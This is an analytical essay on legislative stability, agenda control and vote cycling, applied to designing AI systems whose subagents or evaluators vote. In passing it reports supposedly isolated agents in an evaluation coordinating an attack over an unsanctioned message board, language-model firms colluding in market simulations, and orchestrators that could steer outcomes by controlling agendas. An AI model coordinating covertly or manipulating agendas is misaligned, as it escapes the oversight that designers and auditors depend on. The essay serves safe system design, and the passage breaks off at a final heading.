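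Plott and Merlob, in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, let a designer choose the subcommittees, their chairs, the alternatives available to each and the voting rules. The designer could not dictate a choice and knew little about the members' preferences, but could still steer the group towards preferred outcomes. The core of the resulting game accurately predicted the group's choices. The participants thought the procedure was fair, so a lack of complaints is not evidence that the rules are neutral.

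Charging for changes gave less encouraging results. Herzberg and Wilson (1987) showed in theory that large enough decision costs alone can make collective choices stable. They later tested charging every member a fixed fee whenever a proposal passed. Even a small fee creates a core in the Fiorina and Plott committees that lacked one. But when a core already existed, the fee scattered the outcomes more widely, and some committees never left the bad status quo. Palfrey suggests that members were looking ahead and rejected improvements for fear of paying for further changes. A designer who penalizes every change to stop a money pump could get an agent that refuses good changes too.

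### "Why so much stability?"

Legislatures are larger than these committees and decide many more issues, so the theory gives even less reason to expect stability from them. Yet they pass laws without endless reversals, and most laws then stay in force for years. In 1981 Tullock asked, "Why so much stability?" and proposed vote trading as the answer.

Shepsle and Weingast (1981), in *Structure-induced equilibrium and legislative choice*, rejected vote trading as the explanation for legislative stability because nobody enforces the trades. They argued that legislatures are stable because their rules keep most comparisons between alternatives from coming to a vote.

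Committees impose much of this restriction. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987) quotes Woodrow Wilson, who in 1885 called congressional committees "dim dungeons of silence" because so many bills disappeared in them. It tries to explain why other members put up with this by examining the order in which committees propose, amend and veto. Committee members usually help negotiate the final version of a bill with the other chamber, so if the floor amends their bill against their wishes, they get another chance to change or kill it.

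This explains how a law can survive when a majority would vote against it. It doesn't show that legislatures adopted the rules to prevent cycles, and political scientists have offered two other reasons for the rules.

### Committees as experts

Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel argued in the late 1980s that a legislature restricts amendments to reward committees for finding things out. Their theory applies even to a single issue, where votes would not cycle anyway.

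Suppose a legislature must choose a policy without knowing its exact result, which will be 3 units above or below the policy's target with equal probability. The median legislator wants a result of 0, and a committee wants 2. The committee can study the problem and learn which way the error will go. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the result and its ideal, and the current policy's target is 0.

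| | Median legislator's loss | Committee's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 9 | 13 |
| Study, with amendments allowed | 0 | 4 |
| Study, with no amendments | 4 | 0 |

If amendments are allowed, the legislature uses what the committee has learned to get a result of 0. Lying would not help the committee, because it would move the result to 6 or −6, both further from 2. If the legislature bans amendments, the committee proposes a policy that produces a result of 2, and the legislature accepts it because the current policy would miss by 3.

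The study is therefore worth 9 to the committee if amendments are allowed and 13 if they are not. If the work involved is a loss of 10 to the committee, it will do the study only when its bill cannot be amended. The median legislator is then better off under the restrictive rule, losing 4 instead of 9. But the legislature has to commit to this rule in advance, because a majority would want to amend the bill once the study is finished.

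An observer could easily mistake this legislature for one that restricts amendments to prevent cycles, because the rules and the stable outcomes would look the same.

### Parties and the agenda

The other reason, according to Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, is that the leaders of the majority party control the agenda and keep off the floor any bill that most of the party's members oppose. Their main evidence is that the US House seldom passes a bill that most of the majority party opposes, but often passes one that most of the minority party opposes.

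This is plausible, given what Ali and colleagues proved about the power of a setter who can adapt the agenda. But a majority party also has the most votes, and Bianco and colleagues point out that a result it likes might have been the same if its leaders had done nothing. Krehbiel raised this objection in the 1990s, and answering it requires an estimate of what unrestricted voting would have produced.

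Bianco and colleagues describe such an estimate for a 1974 Senate debate over renewing federal aid to schools. The two main issues were racial integration, including the busing of pupils, and the amount of aid. The Democrats had a majority, and the original bill was liberal on both issues. Amendments then made it more conservative on race. The final bill lay inside the uncovered set of the whole Senate but outside the uncovered set of the Democrats alone, which counts against party control in this case. However, this is only one bill, and Senate leaders have much less power over amendments than House leaders do.

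Restrictive rules have become far more common in the House. Donald Wolfensberger, a former staff director of the House Rules Committee, found that they made up 15 percent of the rules for debating bills in 1977–78 and 70 percent in 1993–94. In 2017–18 the House considered no bills under a fully open rule.

The timing fits party control better than the prevention of cycles. The parties were moving apart in these decades, and votes increasingly followed a single left–right division. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who place legislators on a scale according to their votes, estimate that one dimension now accounts for over 90 percent of individual votes in Congress. If the House restricted amendments mainly because several issues made its majorities unstable, it should have needed the restrictions less as votes came to follow one division. Information does not easily explain the rise in restrictions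 either, unless the House came to need much more expertise from its committees.

### How often real votes cycle

Rules can explain stability only if there are cycles for them to prevent. Riker thought there were, and one of his examples was a 1956 bill to help pay for school buildings. Representative Adam Clayton Powell proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The House adopted it by 225 to 192 and then rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194.

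In simplified form, Riker's account divides the House into three groups with Condorcet's rankings.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of aid and desegregation | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Supporters of aid who opposed desegregation | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |
| Opponents of aid | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |

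If any two of the groups outnumber the third, the amended bill beats the original, the original beats no bill, and no bill beats the amended one. But the House never voted between the original bill and no bill, so Riker had to infer that the original would have won. The next year the House killed a similar bill without the amendment by 208 votes to 203, which casts doubt on that inference. His inference that a majority preferred the amended bill to the original is also open to doubt, since some opponents of aid may have voted for the amendment only to sink the bill.

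Riker claimed to find other cycles in the congressional dispute of 1846 over slavery in land taken from Mexico and in the debates on electing senators directly. Gerry Mackie re-examined these and many other cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and concluded that almost none of the published cycles were real. Mackie's criticism of the Powell case is persuasive, but incomplete voting records also limit what it can prove. A legislature that votes on an amendment and then on the bill makes only two of the three comparisons. If the version that wins the first vote also passes, it has beaten both alternatives, so the three options do not form a cycle. If it then fails, as Powell's amended bill did, the records cannot show whether there was a cycle.

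Elections in which voters rank the candidates are better evidence, because the majority preference between any two candidates can be computed from the ballots. In 2014, Adrian Van Deemen reviewed 37 studies covering 265 elections and counted 25 cycles, or 9.4 percent. That figure may be too high, since researchers are more likely to write about an election that had a cycle. Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann took 883 sets of three candidates from the ballots of real elections, most of them held by British organisations, and found cycles in 0.7 percent. Of 189 ranked-choice elections in the United States between 2004 and 2022, only a 2021 Minneapolis city council race had a cycle.

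Cycles are much rarer when there are more voters. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, analysed more than 10,000 of its polls. Cycles appeared in 17 percent of those with at least 10 votes, 2.1 percent of those with at least 100, and 1.2 percent of those with at least 300. Most composite agents would have fewer than 10 subagents, so the low rates from public elections are a poor guide to them.

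Surveys can stand in for ranked ballots, but they add sampling error. *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* uses national election surveys from Germany, France and elsewhere to study how often the majority preferences in a sample match those of the population. When two options are nearly tied, replacing a few respondents can create a cycle in the sample or hide one.

All these elections also had few candidates, often spread along a left–right line. Budgets and other laws with several adjustable parts are closer to the case where theory predicts that cycles are normal, but nobody has ranked ballots for them.

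### What a stable record can prove

If a composite agent stays at (1,1) through a thousand votes, an auditor can't tell why from that record alone. A germaneness rule would explain it, but so would ideal points that all lie on one line with the median at (1,1), in which case the rule does nothing. The subagents might also be ignoring small gains, or an agenda setter might like (1,1) and never propose anything else.

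The same difficulty arises in legislatures, even when the votes seem to follow a single dimension. Party leaders who allow only votes that unite their own side will produce a record that looks one-dimensional, whatever members think about the issues that never come up. Poole and Rosenthal's estimates are based on the votes that were held, so they cannot show how members would have divided on amendments that a restrictive rule kept out.

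A rule change gives better evidence if preferences stay much the same. Israel came close to such a test in 1996, when voters began to elect the prime minister on a separate ballot from the parliament. Supporters of the reform expected it to strengthen the large, moderate parties. Bianco and colleagues found that voters' positions had changed only slightly since 1992, but that small parties won more seats. In 1992 the Labor Party had been large and central enough for its position to be the core. After the reform, the parliament's uncovered set was much larger. The parliament later restored the old system.

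Israel's reform affected stability by changing who sat in the parliament, without restricting what members could propose. Two elections are not much evidence, and other things happened in Israel between them. Still, comparing them shows that the old parliament's stability did not require any restriction on proposals, which could not have been learned from decades of stable votes under one system.

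A software auditor can improve on this by running copies of the agent with the same subagents but different rules. If the agent leaves (1,1) only when the germaneness rule is off, that rule was keeping it there.

### Legislatures simulated with language models

Researchers have begun to run legislatures in this way with language models as members. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulates elections, parliaments and negotiations with government offices in seven countries, and lets researchers switch one mechanism on or off while keeping the rest fixed. The parliaments consider 100 invented bills, and their members run on small open-weight models such as Gemma 4 12B and gpt-oss-20b.

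Each bill goes to a committee of nine. The members say how large they want it to be, and the chair then picks a scale from 0 to 1.5, where 1 is the original proposal and 0 kills the bill. The chair is therefore both a gatekeeper and an agenda setter. Bills that survive go through budget talks and lobbying before the whole parliament votes.

However, the payoffs make a majority cycle unlikely. For a legislator elected by a district, a bill of scale s is worth s(0.7e + 0.3p) − 0.5s², where e is the bill's effect on the district and p is 1 if the party supports the bill and −1 if it opposes it. This value peaks when s equals 0.7e + 0.3p and falls steadily on either side. A member whose district gains 1 unit and whose party supports the bill wants it at its original scale. If the district loses 1 unit instead, the peak is at −0.4, so the member wants to kill the bill.

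Preferences over the scale are therefore single-peaked, and a majority vote on it would have a stable winner under any rules. The budget talks involve two issues, quantity and cost, but the chair settles them with the government office instead of putting them to a majority vote. Onami and colleagues conclude that language models can reproduce some patterns political scientists have observed. Their design can be used to test the power of a chair or a lobby, but a stable result would not show whether committees prevent chaos.

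Earlier simulations are less relevant to this question. Onami and colleagues discuss Political Actor Agent, a 2025 system that uses language models to predict how real legislators will vote, based partly on their Wikipedia profiles. They object that it leaves out committees and the drafting of amendments. A structure-induced equilibrium would arise at those stages because they determine which alternatives come up, whereas a model that only votes yes or no on a finished bill has no effect on that choice.

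## Applying the rules inside an AI system

No published AI system appears to use structure-induced equilibrium by name. Some systems have parts that vote, and others give each part control of certain decisions, but their designers drew mainly on moral philosophy, reinforcement learning and economics. The translation in the table below and the design after it are therefore untested inferences from political science.

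| In a legislature | In an AI system |
|---|---|
| Members | Subagents that score plans, such as reward models, modules or separate copies of a language model |
| Status quo | The plan or settings now in force |
| Jurisdiction | Exclusive permission to change certain variables |
| Germaneness rule | A check that rejects any proposal to change more than one variable |
| Agenda setter | The component that generates options and puts them in order, often called the orchestrator |
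| Standing rules | Code and permissions that the subagents cannot edit |

### Three evaluators and two parameters

Suppose an AI system runs software projects. For each job, it must decide how many copies of a coding model to use as workers and how many hours to spend on testing. Each number can be anything from 0 to 4. The ideal plan has 0 workers and 0 hours for a cost evaluator, 4 workers and 1 hour for a speed evaluator, and 1 worker and 4 hours for a safety evaluator. Each evaluator ranks plans higher the closer they are to its ideal. These are the ideal points of A, B and C, so free voting over packages can cycle.

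There are only 25 possible plans, so the designer can have each evaluator score all of them in advance. Those 75 scores settle all 300 possible votes between two plans and show where the cycles are. The system then chooses a plan as follows:

1. The designers fix the two parameters, their ranges and a starting plan of 2 workers and 2 hours, in code that no part of the system can edit.
2. The code opens the number of workers for proposals, then the number of hours, and repeats this order.
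3. Each evaluator in turn proposes the value it likes best for the open parameter, unless that value is already in force.
4. A validator rejects any proposal that would also change the other parameter.
5. The evaluators vote without exchanging messages. A proposal passes if at least two of them prefer it to the current plan.
6. Once a full round passes with no change, the system carries out the plan. If this hasn't happened after 30 votes, it stops and asks a person.

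In the first round, proposals for 0 and 4 workers fail, and the safety evaluator's proposal for 1 worker passes. Proposals for 0 and 4 hours also fail, and the speed evaluator's proposal for 1 hour passes. Four more proposals fail in the second round, so the system settles on 1 worker and 1 hour after ten votes.

The log should also include audit votes, which compare whole plans but have no effect. Entry 11 is an audit vote.

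| Entry | Plan in force | Proposal | Cost | Speed | Safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 workers, 2 hours | 1 worker, 2 hours | Yes | No | Yes | Adopted |
| 5 | 1 worker, 2 hours | 1 worker, 1 hour | Yes | Yes | No | Adopted |
| 11 | 1 worker, 1 hour | 2 workers, 2 hours | No | Yes | Yes | Blocked, changes two parameters |

The three entries together form a majority cycle. Without entry 11, the log would look the same as the log of a system with no cycle.

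A more serious warning sign is a plan that comes back into force after another has replaced it. This means the validator let a package through, the evaluators' preferences are not separable, or an evaluator changed between votes. If the log records each evaluator's version and scores, an auditor can tell which of these was the cause.

| Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| One parameter per proposal | The speed and safety evaluators restore the starting plan, and the cycle begins again |
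| Parameters fixed in code | A majority redefines the issues to get a different plan |
| Fixed order, with proposals from every evaluator | The orchestrator omits or reorders options to get the plan it prefers |
| No messages between evaluators | Two evaluators trade votes and pass a package in pieces |
| Rules that the system cannot edit | A majority suspends the one-parameter rule |
| Limit on the number of votes | The votes go round forever because preferences are not separable |

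None of these rules makes the plan safe. The system ends up with 1 hour of testing although the safety evaluator wanted 4. If the designers think a job needs at least 3 hours, they should allow only 3 or 4. The same procedure then leads to 1 worker and 3 hours.

The designers could also skip the votes, ask each evaluator for its favourite value of each parameter, and take the medians. With these preferences the result is the same, and nobody has to put the proposals in order. An evaluator acting alone gains nothing by misreporting its favourite. If its favourite is above the median, it can move the median only by reporting a value below it, which makes the result worse for that evaluator.

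Adding a fourth evaluator can also help prevent a cycle, just as a fourth subagent gave A, B and C a core. Liu and colleagues prove that three options can form a majority cycle with any number of voters from three up, except four. Each voter's ranking can support at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so four voters can supply at most eight votes, but the cycle needs nine, three for each comparison. Four voters can still produce a cycle among four options.

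### Other ways for subagents to share control

Richard Ngo has also considered how a coalition of subagents could make decisions. Subagents can lie about what they want, so Ngo looks for procedures that each of them does best to follow. Ngo's simplest examples are:

- giving each subagent sole responsibility for one type of decision
- picking a subagent at random for each decision
- having the subagents vote between two options
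- letting one subagent choose which other subagent to delegate to
- using different methods for different types of decision

Giving one evaluator sole responsibility for part of a plan is like giving a committee jurisdiction over it, but without a vote. If the speed evaluator sets the number of workers and the safety evaluator sets the hours, the result is 4 workers and 4 hours, the same wasteful plan that committees of specialists produce. Random choice avoids this plan but always gives an extreme one. If each evaluator's loss is its squared distance from its ideal, all three have a higher expected loss under random choice than under a plan with 1 worker and 1 hour.

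A series of pairwise votes encourages strategic voting. Delegation avoids the series but makes the subagent that delegates very powerful.

Ngo suggests that a single agent use prediction markets to settle its beliefs, auctions to choose its plans, and votes to decide which values to judge the plans by. Markets suit beliefs because later observations can show who was right, but no observation can do this for values.

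Ngo favours settling the votes by random ballot, which gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Arrow's theorem does not apply to this method because the method involves chance. Random ballots also encourage subagents to bargain, since two of them may both prefer a compromise to a gamble between their favourites. Ngo points out that subagents may also adopt extreme positions beforehand to win larger concessions.

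In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) give a reason to doubt random ballots without bargaining. They represent a subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and define its utility from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. They prove that averaging the subagents' distributions, which amounts to picking a subagent at random, can never leave one subagent better off than it would be alone without leaving another worse off.

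Raising each subagent's probabilities to a power that reflects its weight, then multiplying the results together, can benefit every subagent if there are at least three possible outcomes. With only two outcomes and two subagents that disagree, this method cannot benefit both. These results apply to fixed probabilities, so they do not rule out gains from bargaining before a random ballot.

### The moral parliament

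Philosophers have proposed a similar arrangement for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops it in more detail. In an imaginary parliament, each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks the theory is to be true. The delegates bargain as if a random ballot will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Expecting a random ballot gives even a majority a reason to compromise, and choosing by vote count avoids the risk of picking an option that hardly any delegates support.

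In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pie, which Kira would enjoy most. Another 30 also care about vertebrates and want the linguine, and 10 care about all animals and want the curry. The last 20 forbid pork but accept either of the other dishes. The largest group would choose the pie, and the linguine is acceptable to the most delegates. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry because nobody strongly objects to it. This is their judgement of how the bargaining would go, since they do not specify how much each group cares.

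The false lottery would be hard to use in an AI system. Newberry and Ord can stipulate that the delegates never learn how the parliament really decides. Subagents that learn from past results could find out, and a majority would then have less reason to compromise. A designer might have to hold a real lottery and accept that it will sometimes pick an unpopular option.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge that their parliament can produce Condorcet's cycle. They also describe a dilemma about how much to decide at once. If the parliament makes many small decisions separately, delegates can't give way on a matter they care little about in return for one they care about more, so every theory may agree that a different series of choices would have been better. One vote on everything would solve this, but nobody could work out the result in practice.

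The drawback of a germaneness rule is that it keeps decisions small, which is how D, E and F ended up funding nothing. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense to decide which questions to put to the parliament. A designer needs a more exact rule, because the code has to specify which variables belong in the same vote.

Some questions don't need a vote because the agent can divide what is at stake. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss splitting donations among charities in proportion to one's confidence in the theories that recommend them. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars roughly this way. An agent could divide a research budget like this, but it has to choose between testing a piece of software for 1 hour and testing it for 4.

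### Ethical theories that vote

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained small agents in which several ethical theories jointly controlled the actions. The agents moved around a grid containing versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards someone else. A utilitarian theory counted all harm equally, while a deontological theory counted only harm that the agent caused. Each theory had a credence, a weight for how likely it was to be right.

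In their first method, Nash voting, each theory has a budget to spend on votes for or against actions, and learns to vote strategically. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence and takes the action with the highest total. When there was only one decision to make, each theory spent its whole budget on its favourite action, so the theory with more credence always won, however many people were on the track. When the agent faced two dilemmas in a row and didn't know how serious the second would be, the theories sometimes saved votes for it.

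Nash voting also failed to find a compromise in a version with three actions, where X is the number of people on the main track.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is a reasonable compromise when X is large, but apart from minor artefacts the agent never chose it. When the theories were trained without information about which opponent they faced, the agent chose it occasionally. Ecoffet and Lehman also warn, without testing it, that a theory might deliberately create high-stakes situations for its rival so that the rival uses up its budget.

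The second method, variance voting, removes strategic voting. It rescales each theory's scores so that they vary by the same amount on average, then adds them up, weighted by the agent's credence in each theory. With this method, the agent chose the compromise when the credences were similar, and its choices depended on the number of people at risk. But adding an option that neither theory favored could change its choice.

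A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the theories have equal credence, and the trolley will hit either 2 or 10 people, with equal probability, unless the agent diverts it towards 1 person. With 10 people on the track, the utilitarian theory favours diverting by 2.81 rescaled points and the deontological theory favours doing nothing by 2, so the agent diverts the trolley. Now add a doomsday action that scores −300 for the utilitarian theory and −10 for the deontological one. The rescaling shrinks the utilitarian margin to 0.06 and the deontological margin to 0.22, so the agent does nothing.

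Variance voting scales each subagent's scores by their variance across the available options, so an orchestrator that controls the list of options could manipulate the result by adding terrible ones. In a majority vote between two plans, a third plan that never reaches a vote makes no difference. However, variance voting avoids majority cycles as long as its scaling stays fixed, because it ranks actions by a single total.

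### Advisors that get stuck

An agent can also stall without any majority cycle. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes splitting a task among several advisors. Each advisor estimates the future reward that each action will bring for its own part of the task. An aggregator adds up the estimates and takes the action with the highest total.

An agent that adds up its advisors' estimates can get stuck when every advisor assumes that it will control all later actions. Suppose two advisors have different goals, each one step away and worth 1 point. The agent can reach only one, because reaching either ends the task. A point received one step later counts as 0.9. Going to either goal now is worth 1 in total. If the agent waits, each advisor expects to reach its own goal on the next step, so waiting seems to be worth 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. The agent therefore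 waits, and it waits again at the next step because the calculation is the same.

Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor, and one occurred in their experiments with the game Pac-Boy. The player collects fruit in a small maze while avoiding two ghosts, and each place where fruit may appear has its own advisor. When each step of delay multiplied a reward's value by 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering this factor to 0.4 gave nearly optimal play, but the advisors then had trouble detecting distant fruit when the researchers added noise to the rewards.

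A better solution was to have each advisor predict what the aggregator would do next. In the two-goal example, an advisor would then predict that waiting leads only to more waiting. Laroche and colleagues prove that this method finds the best overall policy if every advisor observes the full situation. This guarantee didn't cover Pac-Boy, where each advisor observed only its own part, but the method still played nearly optimally and handled noise much better.

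An agent with conflicting advisors sometimes keeps moving among several states without reaching any goal. Its log would show repeated states, as in a majority cycle, even though no votes took place. An auditor therefore needs the scores behind each choice as well as the list of states.

### What newer systems do instead

These experiments used small, simple environments. Recent work on combining objectives has mostly moved away from voting. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets people rank moral theories, with higher-ranked theories taking priority. In its running example, a utilitarian theory favours stealing insulin, while an absolute rule favours waiting. Disagreements between theories of equal rank still have to be settled by another method.

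*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses a formula with one adjustable setting to combine objectives. At one extreme, the formula takes the average score, and at the other, it takes the lowest. *Projection Optimization* (2025) uses a related family of formulas to train language models with several reward models. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead groups simulated agents by their values and learns a separate policy for each group. This leaves open which policy to use when the groups must act together.

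*PsychoAlign*, a system presented in 2026, is closer to the design with three evaluators. One language-model agent tries to be as useful as possible without ethical limits, another checks the result against a chosen moral framework, and a mediator settles their disagreements. The system scored 0.852 on a test of answer quality, compared with 0.792 for Constitutional AI, a method that trains a single model on written principles. It also measures the tension between its agents, which was highest for dilemmas between competing values and stayed similar when the researchers repeated the test. An auditor could use this measure to find decisions that need a closer look. The mediator avoids majority cycles but gives one component the final say.

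### Voting rules for groups of language models

Language models can also vote as separate agents. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of a model represent three groups, each trying to get as many points as possible for its group. One copy chose the only plan that would go to a vote. If that plan failed, every group received a fallback payoff.

In the 12 GPT-4.1 games where the groups' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, and at least one group lost points each time. When the vote had to be unanimous, only two of 24 passed, and both benefited everyone. Requiring unanimity therefore prevented harm but usually left the groups with the fallback.

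Ali then ran 60 games under unanimity with a Qwen model. In every game, the representative most at risk of a loss asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups, but the proposer often offered something else. The table shows the payoffs in one game.

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Available, but not offered | 57 | 47 | 50 |
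| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The requesting group's representative vetoed the offer, so the proposer's group got 41 points when it could have had 57. Across the 60 games, six ended with a plan that benefited everyone. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Picking plans at random would have put a plan that benefited everyone to the vote about half the time.

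Theories of agenda control assume that the setter knows how to use its power, but this proposer often did not. A designer should not rely on such mistakes, especially as models improve. The log should also record requests that never reach a vote, because from the ballots alone, the representative who had asked for a compromise would look like the obstacle.

A majority can also be stable at a minority's expense, which a check for cycles alone would not detect. *LLM Economist* (2025) simulates societies in which language-model workers elect someone each year to set taxes. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 percent worse off than the other two.

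### Enforcing rules on AI agents

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose governing groups of agents with a "governance graph" that specifies who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry penalties, and how the system records and reviews evidence. A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), tested this in simulated markets where firms run by language models chose how much to produce. Severe collusion fell from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent. Prompts telling the models not to collude produced no reliable improvement.

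This favours putting a germaneness rule in code, but a prompt can sometimes work. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) reports experiments in which written principles in a prompt and a guard that tracked where requests came from both reduced rule violations to zero. A guard that made only local checks missed 22 cases that tracking would have stopped. Without any such rules, agents committed more violations when their fallback was worse. This is another reason to choose the fallback carefully, besides the power it gives an agenda setter.

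In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue for building AI systems from components with deliberately limited abilities and permissions. For example, no single agent should have access to private data, untrusted web pages and outside communication at once. Such a limit resembles a jurisdiction, although its purpose is security rather than stable voting. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) likewise draws on the study of human organisations, including how they divide tasks and control the flow of information.

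### Where the comparison with legislatures breaks down

Unlike legislators, subagents may share one neural network. If the three evaluators are the same model with different prompts, further training can change all their ideal points at once. Lee and colleagues analyse a related effect: encouraging a benevolent persona in a language model also strengthens a hostile counterpart. In their theory, bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than only reinforcing the benevolent one.

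Even with separate models, training one evaluator may not have the effect its developers want. In the software example, the speed evaluator has the median preference for testing hours, so training the safety evaluator to prefer more testing would not change the final plan. Raising the speed evaluator's ideal from 1 hour to 3 would raise the plan's testing time to 3 hours. Developers should freeze the evaluators while the system is in use and repeat the tests for cycles after any training.

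Discussion can change preferences too. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that identical language models became more utilitarian in their moral judgements when they deliberated as a group. Evaluators that talk before voting might therefore change their ideal points as well as trade votes.

Preferences are also unlikely to be separable in many real plans. Suppose the safety evaluator still likes 1 worker and 4 hours of testing best, but wants about 4 hours of testing for every worker. Once the other evaluators have cut testing to 1 hour, it prefers no workers to one whose code is undertested. It joins the cost evaluator in cutting the workers to 0, and the two then cut the testing to 0. The one-parameter rule has led the system to cancel the job, although two of the three evaluators had ideal plans with at least one worker.

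A designer could combine the two parameters into a single issue by listing a few complete plans, but votes among those plans can cycle. The designer could instead redefine the parameters, for instance as the number of workers and the hours of testing per worker. That might suit the safety evaluator but still make the other evaluators' preferences depend on both numbers.

The designer may also be unable to identify the subagents. Separate evaluators are easy to list, but a single language model may have conflicting tendencies that do not correspond to distinct parts. Several preference orderings can fit the model's answers even if none belongs to a separate voter that the designer could give a jurisdiction. *Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue about AI alignment, argues that researchers still lack a good mathematical account of agents made up of other agents. Lee and colleagues have since offered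 one, but their account describes how probabilities combine, not how to find voters inside a trained model.

Even when the evaluators are separate, the orchestrator usually decides which plans they see, how to describe them and when to stop. An orchestrator that can look ahead and adapt its agenda may get the plan it prefers chosen without casting a vote. Hyland and colleagues warn that an orchestrator with full access to information and tools would recreate the single all-powerful agent that the design was meant to avoid. They suggest giving orchestrators narrow tasks, having several check one another, making the rules for assigning work visible, and referring safety-critical decisions to people or certified systems.

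Those checks work only if the components cannot coordinate secretly. In an OpenAI evaluation, supposedly isolated agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on another company (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

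## Comparing restricted voting with a single utility function

Under the germaneness rule, subagents A, B and C stay at (1,1), and no series of permitted votes can form a cycle. Decision theorists usually set a stricter standard, calling an agent coherent if it acts as though it were maximising a single utility function. They argue that any other agent wastes resources. The rule prevents an agent from spending resources only to end up where it started, but it sometimes causes waste by making the agent pass up a free gain.

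### Committees that must agree

The AI researcher John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that an agent can avoid money pumps without having a utility function. Suppose an agent prefers a pizza with either pepperoni or mushrooms to plain cheese, and likes one with both toppings best. It won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom one for pepperoni. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning that it neither ranks one of these two pizzas above the other nor considers them equally good. If it were indifferent, it would swap freely.

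Wentworth describes this agent as a committee that must agree unanimously. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. Each approves any swap that doesn't make it worse off. Nobody can money-pump this committee, because a series of swaps that returned it to its original pizza minus a fee would leave both members worse off, so at least one member would have to approve a swap that hurt it.

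The same description fits any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as they contain no cycle. The minimum number of committee members is the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example. This is the smallest number of scales needed so that the agent prefers B to A exactly when B is higher on all of them.

Unanimity also explains choices that depend on history. Wentworth imagines somebody who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if we treat "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states. Similarly, in financial markets, the same prices can lead to different trades depending on which traders hold the wealth, and the traders will never vote to redistribute it.

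### What an observer would see under the one-issue rule

An observer who saw only the permitted votes of A, B and C could also describe them in Wentworth's way. Every successful proposal brings one of the two amounts closer to 1. Apart from swaps between amounts equally far from 1, the agent behaves like a committee of two imaginary members, neither of whom resembles A, B or C, who must both agree. One wants 1 unit of money and doesn't care about time, and the other wants 1 unit of time and doesn't care about money.

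The imaginary committee is misleading for D, E and F, who each want one unit for their own project and nothing for the others. Each of its three members wants to spend nothing on one project, so all three would approve a move from (1/3,1/3,1/3) to (0,0,0). The three real subagents would all prefer to stay at (1/3,1/3,1/3). The agent's trades are consistent, but they fit preferences that none of its subagents has.

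The missing comparisons also have different causes. A unanimity committee turns down a swap because some member objects to it, but the germaneness rule blocks a move from (1,1) to (1.5,1.5) that a majority wants, by keeping it from a vote. If the rule lapses, that majority acts and the cycle returns, whereas a unanimity committee has no underlying cycle.

### Selling packages from outside

The germaneness rule protects the agent only if it covers every way of changing the outcome. It fails to do so if, for example, the validator checks only the subagents' own proposals, but an outside trader can offer a contract that changes money and time together, and the subagents can accept it by majority vote.

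When the agent is at (1,1), the trader offers a contract that moves it to (2.5,2.5). This brings B and C each 0.88 units closer to their ideal points, so they will pay any fee below 0.88. The voting rule that was supposed to stop the pump then returns the agent to (1,1), because A and C vote to cut money to 1 and A and B vote to cut time to 1. The trader can then sell the same contract again. If it can also charge for the two cuts, it earns up to 1.85 per round, compared with 1.16 for the original cycle through (2,2) and (2,1).

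B and C could avoid this by looking ahead. According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, a convincing money pump must work on an agent that knows in advance what decisions it will face. If B and C know that later votes will cancel the contract, they have no reason to buy it. A designer who can't count on the subagents to look ahead should make the validator compare the outcome before and after every transaction, whoever proposed it.

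A fee also changes what the agent has, so a validator that counts the fee as a separate variable would treat every paid trade as a package and reject it. This would protect the agent from money pumps but also prevent it from buying anything.

### The pizza contract

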